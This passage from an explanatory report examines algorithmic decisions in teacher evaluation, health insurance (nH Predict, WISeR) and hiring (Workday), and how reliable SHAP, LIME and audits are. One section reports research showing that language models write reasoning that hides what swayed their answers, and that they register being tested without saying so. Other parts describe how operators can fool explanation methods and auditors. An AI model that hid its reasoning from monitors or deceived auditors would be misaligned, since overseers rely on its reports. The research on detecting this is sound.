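Correcting a clerical mistake in C's file moves A from below average to average. The real method is much more complicated, but it also estimates teachers' scores together. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score without running the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's score. This is entanglement, with a person's job depending on each score. A teacher who knew the formula would still have needed confidential records about other teachers' pupils to check the score.

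In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, allowed the union's main claim to go to trial. The US Constitution requires a fair procedure before a public body takes away a protected job, and Smith reasoned that the procedure could not be fair if teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He did not order SAS to reveal its method. He wrote that if a public agency's use of a secret method denies people a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and let the company keep its secrets.

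The ruling did not establish that any score was wrong. Smith rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use. He reasoned that the Constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise methods. The case never reached trial, and in October 2017 the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not verify.

Michigan could test Epic's model without knowing its formula, because doctors can establish later whether a patient had sepsis. Houston had no similar test for whether someone was a good teacher, so the calculation was the only thing left to examine.

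### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The best-known American lawsuit over AI and health insurance concerns nH Predict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the government's insurance for older people. The tool compares a patient with six million others in a database, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, according to Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*. It estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility and how much they will recover there, and it shows where similar patients went afterwards.

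If an estimate like this comes from past stays, it shows how long similar patients stayed, which may not be how long they needed to stay. Some may have left because their insurer stopped paying. The health risk score that treated past spending as a measure of need had a similar flaw.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing facility that July, although his doctor thought he still needed care. He lost several appeals, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

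The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company knew its model "has a 90% error rate". Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) that this figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If the company denied 100,000 claims, then, about 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. The model's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every other denial was right, to 99.98%, if every other denial was wrong. The 90% figure may not hold for denials that weren't appealed, because patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases or more help from relatives.

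High reversal rates are also normal in this market. According to figures that Potter cites, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023, and patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. A 90% reversal rate is therefore poor evidence that nH Predict made UnitedHealth's decisions worse than other insurers'. It is better evidence that denials in general are often overturned when they are reviewed.

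A reversal doesn't show that the prediction was wrong, either. The tool might correctly estimate that people like Lokken usually leave after about three weeks, while Lokken himself needed longer. His case would count as a correct denial in the 90% calculation because he lost.

The company denies that it uses the tool to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. It says they refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 doctors, who decide by Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool. But it also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient should stay. A low estimate could therefore lead to an earlier review and an earlier chance of denial, even if the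 doctor never saw the estimate.

The plaintiffs' stronger evidence is about how managers used the predictions. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, describes internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If managers enforced that target, staff had to treat the estimate as an instruction. The harm would then have been the same even with a perfectly calibrated model, because about half of all patients need longer than a typical stay.

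A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). But naviHealth's staff and software arrived together in July 2019, so it is unclear from the increase which was responsible.

The lawsuit may not show it either. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining case is mainly a contract dispute over whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The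 company may withhold the data, rules and source code, so the plaintiffs will learn a good deal about how people used nH Predict but won't be able to rerun it on Lokken's file with one fact changed.

The plaintiffs could also win without proving that any denial was medically wrong. One of their theories, set out in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), is that members paid too much for their insurance because they did not get the human review they were buying. Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027.

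### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, the government-run version, has seldom required doctors to get permission before treating someone. That changed in six states in January 2026 with a trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). To be sure Medicare will pay, doctors there now need advance approval for 13 services that officials consider prone to waste, such as steroid injections in the spine. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI, and a human clinician must review every denial.

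The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a request. They lose that payment if the patient wins an appeal, but a poor quality score reduces it by only 5% to 10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records. For example, if a company's share is 10% and a treatment costs $5,000, the company earns $500 for a denial that nobody overturns, or at least $450 with a poor quality score, and nothing for an approval.

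Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. That could mean the reviews were too harsh, or that many of the treatments were as wasteful as officials suspected. To find out, Medicare could ask independent doctors to review a random sample of the denials.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces another batch of more than 800 pages, which the EFF released in October. It includes letters from the agency that runs Medicare to four of the six companies. The letters mostly concern basic administration, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026). Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Zyter,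 in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. In Ohio, Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline to open its website for requests. Virtix had sent blank or incomplete letters, and officials also questioned its pattern of denials.

Genzeon accepted responsibility for its backlog and said that it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said that its clinical reviews were unaffected. Nothing in these explanations suggests that a learned model was the cause. Before the launch, Innovaccer told officials that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready, so the trial's AI may have had no influence on decisions in Ohio for a time.

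The delays are well documented. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while they waited. But Hanson points out that the letters don't establish that anyone permanently lost care they needed. The letters also cover only the first three months.

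Too little is public about what the AI does to say yet how much it matters. It might sort paperwork, or it might recommend denials that a hurried clinician then signs. In either case, a patient who gets a denial letter that gives no reason has no stated reason to dispute. A House committee voted to cut off the trial's funding, but a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December 2026 has kept the trial going.

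### Mobley v. Workday

Many large employers use Workday's software to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, and the plaintiffs now allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability.

A hundred rejections prove little on their own. If each application had a 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who sent 100 would fail every time. One of Mobley's rejections is more revealing because it arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, so probably nobody had read the application. But a written rule, such as rejecting everyone without a particular qualification, could have produced it just as quickly as a model.

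Workday replies that the claims are false, that its tools do not make hiring decisions, and that they look "only at job qualifications, not protected traits", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening* (2026). The last point is a weak defence even if it is true, as Amsterdam found when it left nationality out of its model. The plaintiffs point to gaps in employment, which can be a sign of illness. A model that marks down gaps can penalise someone who spent two years in cancer treatment, even if it has no information about health.

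In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss that disability claim. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicant and the job are both outside the state, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. At this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true, so these rulings don't establish that the tools discriminate.

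The court has also provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period concerned, which suggests how many people one biased model could affect. Workday has had to identify customers that switched on certain AI features. Little is public about which facts the tools use or how they weigh them.

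To prove bias, the plaintiffs would need to compare how the tools treated similarly qualified people from different groups, but Workday and its customers hold the records. Workday says it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups, but detailed results would be much better evidence than its assurance. Employers also choose their own settings, so a tool could be fair at one firm and unfair at another. An applicant usually can't tell whether a program or a person rejected them, and Claims Journal gives this as one likely reason so few people have sued.

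## Whether explanations show what a model is doing

An employer that rejects applicants using a model nobody can read could still give each of them a reason, such as a gap in employment, because software can generate such explanations automatically. An explanation helps an applicant only if the stated reason really did lower their score, and nobody can confirm that by reading the model. Researchers have therefore tested explanation methods on models whose faults or workings they already knew.

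### How three common methods work

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) describes how a model behaves close to one case. It makes perhaps a thousand slightly altered copies of the case, runs the model on all of them, and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies nearest the original. The formula's slopes are the explanation. For the self-employed claimant in the earlier example, who moved house twice and scored 0.23, LIME would report that each move adds roughly 0.14 to the score. That figure is an average over nearby cases. A third move would add 0.17, and removing one would subtract 0.11.

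SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between one case's score and the average score among the features. It borrows a formula from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players. The method begins with no features known, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the model's expected output changes at each step. Because the changes depend on the order, SHAP averages over every possible order:

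φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The value v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The credits always add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score.

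A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, as in "you would have been accepted if you had one more year of experience". A program finds it by altering the case slightly, running the model again, and looking for the smallest change that works. The benefits office reviews claims that score above 0.2, so it could tell the claimant that one fewer move would have avoided the review. It could also say that not being self-employed would have avoided it, by lowering the score to 0.08. Both statements are true, but either one alone gives the claimant an incomplete picture of the model.

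### Two answers from the same formula

The SHAP formula does not specify how to calculate the model's expected output when a feature is unknown, and there are two standard ways to do it. Interventional SHAP fills in the unknown feature with values from everyone in the data. Conditional SHAP uses only values from people who match the known features.

Suppose a model takes two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2, and its output is x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each is 1 half the time. The case to explain is (1,1), where the output is 1, compared with an average output of 0.5 over the data.

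| Features known | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x2 is known and x1 is not. The interventional version draws x1 from everyone, so it expects 0.5. The conditional version looks only at people whose x2 is 1, and all of them have an x1 of 1 as well. There are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half, so the credits are:

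interventional: x1 = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and x2 = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

conditional: x1 = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, and x2 = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

Conditional SHAP gives half the credit to x2, a feature that the model never uses. An engineer looking for a bug would prefer interventional SHAP, which correctly describes the model's calculation. But interventional SHAP runs the model on people who don't exist, with an x1 of 0 and an x2 of 1. That is harmless here because the model ignores x2. A complicated model may behave strangely on such cases, since nothing in its training data resembled them.

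Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree only when the features are independent. Features in a benefits file are rarely independent. Different methods also disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' feature rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5. They want anyone who publishes such explanations to state the choices behind them.

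### Proofs and counterexamples against SHAP

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) proves that the problem in the two-feature example gets worse with more features. If m features carry the same information and the model uses one of them, conditional SHAP gives each 1/m of the credit. With ten such features, the credit for x1 would fall from 0.5 to 0.05. The researchers also added redundant features to the data for real malware detectors. The credit moved away from the features the detectors used, closely following the formula, while the detectors remained just as accurate.

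Conditional SHAP gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use, even if that feature is only loosely related to one it does use. When a model has two features and uses only one, the unused feature's credit is half the difference between the average score of people who share its value and the average score of everyone. Suppose a fraud model is given house moves and nationality but uses only house moves, and the average score is 0.20. In a city where foreign nationals move often and average 0.30, foreign nationality gets a credit of ½ × (0.30 − 0.20) = +0.05. In another city with the same overall average, foreign nationals move less and average 0.14, so the credit is −0.03. Foreign nationality appears to count against people in the first city and in their favour in the second, although both cities use the same model and nationality has no effect on its scores.

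An auditor might still find the +0.05 useful, because foreign nationals in the first city do get higher scores. But comparing the two groups' average scores would show that more simply.

SHAP can give an odd answer even when the features are independent and its two versions agree. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a tiny model where this happens. When x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is. When x1 is 0, the output is −0.5 if x2 is 0 and 1.5 if x2 is 1. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.75.

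For the case (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output, and changing x2 would make no difference. Knowing only x1, the expected output is 1. Knowing only x2, it is 1.25. The credits are therefore:

x1 = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

x2 = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

SHAP assigns zero to the feature that determines the output, because revealing it first raises the expected output by 0.25 and revealing it second lowers it by the same amount. Someone who wanted to know which fact to change would therefore get the wrong answer. A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that the method explains how a case came to differ from the average, and that it has done so correctly here.

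A counterexample establishes that something can happen, but not how often. Létoffé and colleagues, who developed a replacement for SHAP, compared the two tools' rankings of the most important features on 11 datasets. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for flower measurements, so their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the rankings is overstated. Disagreement between the two tools also doesn't establish which is right.

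### Whether people notice planted faults

Some older experiments tested whether explanations help people in practice. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in image classifiers. In one test, they put every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. A model trained on these images was right 97% of the time when shown only the backgrounds. Feature attributions, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, highlighted the backgrounds.

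The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. They firmly rejected models whose faults produced wrong predictions, and mostly gave the predictions as their reason. They were less sure about a model that relied on the background of the photographs. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the attribution method, compared with 3 or 4 for a sound model. Some testers still recommended it.

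Attributions also did not reveal some of the faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the highlighting on those images looked much as it did when the labels were right. Several methods produced nearly the same highlighting even after the researchers replaced the weights in the model's upper layers with random numbers.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied shortcuts that nobody suspects. They ran a similar test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. They warned only some of the participants that a model might rely on something irrelevant. Without a warning, people who saw only predictions gave the faulty model a median rating of 4, while those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation gave it a median of 3. The explanations may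 have made people slightly more cautious, but not enough for them to reject the model.

Among the people who had a warning, only one group gave the faulty model a median rating below 3. This group used a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. Its median rating was 2 for the faulty model and 3 for a sound one.

The 2022 study also included X-rays of children's hands, in which a hospital tag appeared only on images of the youngest group. Attributions highlighted the tag when the researchers chose X-rays that had one. On X-rays without the tag, the attributions gave little sign that a model relied on it. They also often highlighted the tag for models that did not rely on it.

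### Why a watermark lights up

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, offer an explanation for those false alarms. They trained models to tell cats from dogs on three sets of photographs. In the first set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped identify the animal. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it didn't help. The third set had no watermarks.

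The models trained on the first set used the watermark as a clue, as shown by the fall in their AUC from 0.92 to 0.79 on photographs where it no longer indicated the animal. If attributions reflect what a model has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more strongly for these models than for the others.

The explanations depended little on what the model had learned about the watermark. All five methods gave a watermark about twice the average importance, whichever training set the model had learned from. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance of that area, while whether it had been a useful clue in training accounted for only 2% or 3%. The methods gave it the most importance in models that had never seen a watermark. The highlighting looked much like the output of a simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use the model at all.

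The study covers one kind of image model, and a similar experiment with brightness gave the same result. The findings don't apply directly to tables of facts about claimants, but they cast doubt on some well-known successes of attribution methods. If an attribution method had highlighted the surgical ink in the skin-lesion photographs, people would have taken this as proof that the model relied on ink. But the method might have highlighted the ink even if the model didn't rely on it, because ink stands out against skin.

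### What explanations can still do

Selbæk and Hammer make the best recent case that explanations contain real information about a model. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to the feature values and use the total as a prediction. If the explanation is good, the total should be close to the model's output on new cases. They fit only the overall level to the data, so the rest of the prediction comes from the explanation.

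On 13 real datasets, predictors built from SHAP explanations reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, and those built from LIME explanations reproduced about 54%. After the researchers shuffled the effects among the values of each feature, the predictors always did worse than guessing the average. On the yes-or-no tasks, the SHAP predictors predicted the true outcomes with an AUC of 0.895, compared with 0.917 for the models.

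A plain linear model with no explanation involved reached 0.883, so that seemingly small loss is not very reassuring. The missing fifth of the variation in the models' outputs is more informative, because most of it comes from interactions, which a sum of separate effects can't represent. The explanation could therefore be badly wrong for a claimant whose score depends on an interaction.

The test also doesn't measure whether the credit went to the right feature. In the two-feature example, conditional SHAP credits x1 and x2 with 0.25 each. Adding these to the average of 0.5 gives exactly 1, the model's output, so an explanation that credits an unused feature would get a perfect score. For tree-based models, Selbæk and Hammer found that two versions of SHAP scored within 0.001 of each other. Their results support using SHAP to summarise how a model behaves overall, but they are weak evidence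 that it gives any one person the right reason.

Explanations are more useful to someone who already suspects a particular fault. Adebayo and colleagues concluded in 2022 that explanations can confirm a model's reliance on a visible signal if the user knows what to look for. If an engineer at the benefits office suspected that a redesigned form had corrupted the earnings figures, the engineer could compare the average SHAP credit for earnings before and after the change. A sudden jump would be a good reason to inspect that field. In the skin-lesion case, a doctor who suspected the ink could test this directly, without an attribution, by editing the ink out of the photographs and running the model again.

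### How an operator can make an explanation look harmless

An organisation with something to hide can also produce errors in these explanations deliberately. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites several demonstrations that SHAP and LIME can conceal discrimination.

In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues published a trick that exploits the artificial cases these methods create. LIME's altered copies often combine facts that don't belong together, such as an age of 20 and 30 years of employment. An operator can train a second model to recognise such combinations. The system then flags real claimants by nationality but applies a harmless rule about house moves to cases it detects as artificial. LIME learns mostly from the artificial cases, so its explanation mentions house moves. SHAP is harder to fool completely, because its credits must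 add up to the real score.

The proof by Mohseni and colleagues suggests a simpler trick. An operator whose model relies on nationality could add nine features that carry the same information, such as country of birth recorded in different codes. Conditional SHAP would then cut nationality's credit to a tenth of what it was, and nationality might drop out of a list of the five most important features. An auditor who noticed could add the ten credits together, if the feature names made the connection clear.

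An operator can also publish a separate, simple model that matches most of the decisions and looks fair, which researchers call fairwashing. With counterfactual explanations, it can hide unfairness just by choosing which true explanation to give. If a claimant would have avoided a review either by moving house less often or by having a different nationality, the office can mention only the moves.

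These tricks change the explanation but not the decisions, so an auditor who counted how often the system flags real claimants of each nationality would still find the disparity.

### The reasons language models give

A language model can explain its answer in plain English, but it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. Nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the calculation behind the answer, so a separate method is still needed to check it.

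In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic inserted hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

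Those models are now out of date, but the difficulty remains. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning is most informative when a task is too hard for the model to do without intermediate steps, because the model then has to do some of its reasoning in the text. Choosing between two résumés may not be hard enough to require this. The order of the résumés swayed all four language models in the experiment described earlier, and a model might write a paragraph about relevant experience without mentioning the order.

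Researchers with white-box access can look at the model's internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn these lists into text. One copy of the language model converts a list into a written description, and another copy rebuilds the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the information in the list.

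Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some cases the descriptions indicated that the model had registered that it was being tested, although its written output did not mention this. The researchers checked such findings with other methods. In a separate trial, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, and agents with the descriptions did better than those without them.

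The training does not directly require the descriptions to be true. A description could include an invented detail and the second copy could still rebuild the numbers from it, much as conditional SHAP can credit the wrong feature and still add up to the right score. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand a model's mechanisms completely and towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. That work includes monitoring a model's internal activity directly, which has become more urgent as models write down less of their reasoning. These descriptions can help, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

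An employer that rents a language model usually can't see the model's internal activity, but it can fill in a gap in an applicant's employment history and see whether the model's answer changes.

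## What an auditor can find, and with what access

An employer can carry out a small audit by filling in a gap in an applicant's employment history and checking whether the model's answer changes. Regulators, journalists and rejected applicants can do the same if they can send cases to the model. Other methods need records, code or the organisation's cooperation, and they find different faults.

### Five ways to audit a system

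A paired test changes one fact about a case and compares the two decisions, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's model. To test a hiring model for sex discrimination, an auditor might take 1,000 résumés, swap typically male first names for typically female ones, and count how many decisions change in each direction. The auditor should also send some résumés twice unchanged, because a language model may give different answers to the same request. The test would miss a model that marks down applicants from a women's college, since both copies list the same college.

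Some systems respond to what a person does over days or weeks, so auditors simulate users. They open accounts that differ only in one trait, such as declared sex, have a program visit the same pages from each account, and record what each one receives. When Amit Datta and colleagues did this with online advertising in 2015, the accounts marked as female received fewer advertisements for high-paying jobs. Simulated users behave more simply than real ones, and a platform may detect and block them.

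An auditor who has records of real decisions can compare outcomes between groups, and can compare error rates if the records show how each case turned out. The studies of the American health score and the Swedish benefits model worked this way. Records reveal indirect discrimination that a paired test misses, because they include differences in real women's colleges and career breaks that a paired test holds constant. Records are weaker evidence of causes, since groups of real people differ in many ways at once.

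In a code review, the auditor reads the program and traces each decision back to the data and settings behind it. Few researchers get the chance. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code.

An organisation can also audit its own system before releasing it. In a framework by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, staff do this in five stages: they define what the system is for and whom it could harm, identify the people who build it or will be affected by it, collect the design documents, test the system, and decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Internal auditors can stop a bad model before it does much damage, as happened in Amsterdam's pilot, but they work for the organisation whose product they judge.

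### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a lender approves 30% of male applicants and 25% of female ones. An auditor wants only a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting this one (the power). The standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.30 − 0.25)² ≈ 1,250

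The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a gap half as wide takes about four times as many people. With only 100 men and 100 women, the smallest gap the auditor could reliably detect is about 16 points, such as 30% against 14%.

Paired tests need far fewer cases, because the auditor compares each applicant with an otherwise identical copy. If changing "male" to "female" turned approval into rejection for 5% of applicants and never did the reverse, about 160 pairs would give the same statistical power.

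Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, criticises audits that compare one ratio with a fixed threshold regardless of sample size. Under the four-fifths rule, a well-known threshold in American employment practice, a group's selection rate is suspect if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender passes with 83%, even if data from a million applications leave no doubt that the gap is real. A firm that hires six of 20 men and four of 20 women fails with 67%, although chance could easily explain the difference. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to the size of each group and show the smallest gap the data could reveal.

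Testing many small groups also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests 400 groups at the 5% significance level should expect about 20 to appear to be discriminated against even if the system is fair.

### The COMPAS dispute

An audit's verdict also depends on the measure of unfairness, as it did with the advances model and in a dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores in Broward County with their records over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

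The company that made COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. These percentages are the ratings' precision, the share of flags that are right. A rating therefore meant about the same thing for both groups, as a judge would want.

Both sides' figures were correct. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both standards when the groups have different base rates. To see why, suppose each group has 100 people, and in both groups the score flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

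| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

A non-reoffender in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. Flagging 16 of the 80 non-reoffenders in group B would make the two rates equal, but then only 16 of the 32 flags in that group would be correct, and precision there would fall to 50%.

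The same thing happens with any numbers. Write p for the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. The correct flags are the detection rate times p. Multiplying them by (1 − precision) / precision gives the wrongful flags, and dividing those by the share who don't reoffend, 1 − p, gives:

wrongful flag rate = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p)

If two groups have the same detection rate and the same precision, their wrongful flag rates can differ only through p / (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. Groups with different base rates must therefore have different wrongful flag rates, unless the score produces no wrongful flags or no correct ones.

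In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula, that difference alone would make the wrongful flag rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, so the difference in reoffending explains much of the gap that ProPublica found, but not all of it. The rest arose mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who did reoffend (72%, against 52%). If police were more likely to catch Black offenders than white ones, part of the difference in recorded reoffending came from policing.

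Despite the proof, an auditor still has to choose which errors to compare. The case for comparing wrongful flags is strong when a flag can keep someone in jail, because the people wrongly flagged did nothing to deserve it. Missed cases may matter more if a flag only prompts an offer of help.

A difference in outcomes may also have a legitimate cause, such as a qualification the job requires. Ferrara describes a way to test whether group membership still predicts a person's ranking after the auditor accounts for relevant facts. Somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant, and a career break could reasonably be judged relevant or irrelevant.

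### How much access helps

Companies resist showing auditors the inside of their models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what auditors lose without that access by training a second neural network to act as the auditor. They varied how many queries it could make, how large it was (their stand-in for computing power) and how much of the audited model it could access. At the lowest level of access, it received only predictions. Higher levels added the raw score behind each prediction, and then the model's inner layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

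One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five features, and adjusted the training to produce a wide range of gaps. They trained the auditor network on 1,155 of these classifiers and tested it on 253 others.

More queries and more computing helped most. For all but the smaller auditor networks, going from four queries to 100 cut the average error in the estimated gap by 4 to 10 percentage points. Making the network larger cut the error by 2 to 10 points, while more access cut it by only 1 to 3. This is roughly what one would expect, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough outputs needs little else.

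Access mattered much more for detecting falsified answers. A simulated developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different case, one with the opposite prediction but similar confidence. When the auditor saw only predictions, its AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. A bare "no" looks the same whether the model gave it to this applicant or to another. Seeing the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last inner layer added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Even with all three, the auditor averaged only about 0.69 and so made many mistakes.

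These two experiments used tiny classifiers and synthetic data. The auditor also practised on more than a thousand models for which the researchers knew the right answer, which no real auditor could do. A real auditor might have other ways to catch a lie, such as comparing the company's answers with decision letters that applicants kept. The finding that predictions alone are worthless applies to an auditor who has nothing to compare them with.

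Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. An auditor with 3,000 replies but no access to inner layers averaged an AUC of 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of an auditor with 100 replies and one inner layer. With 3,000 replies and one layer, the average was 0.98. But the models had been instructed to tell all the lies in this test. On other kinds of lie, even an auditor with full access and the most data averaged only 0.67. Extra access sometimes made the results worse, possibly because the auditor had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

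### The case against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need much more than a model's inputs and outputs. An auditor who can only send queries cannot try every possible input, and so may miss a rare but serious failure. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and test those changes first. The auditor can also study the model's internal activity, or train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities reappear.

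They also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, training data, code and the developer's own test results. These can help an auditor trace a fault to its source, which the journalists could not do with the Swedish benefits model.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it works on any type of model and shows how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is not enough, since they defend it only as a minimum.

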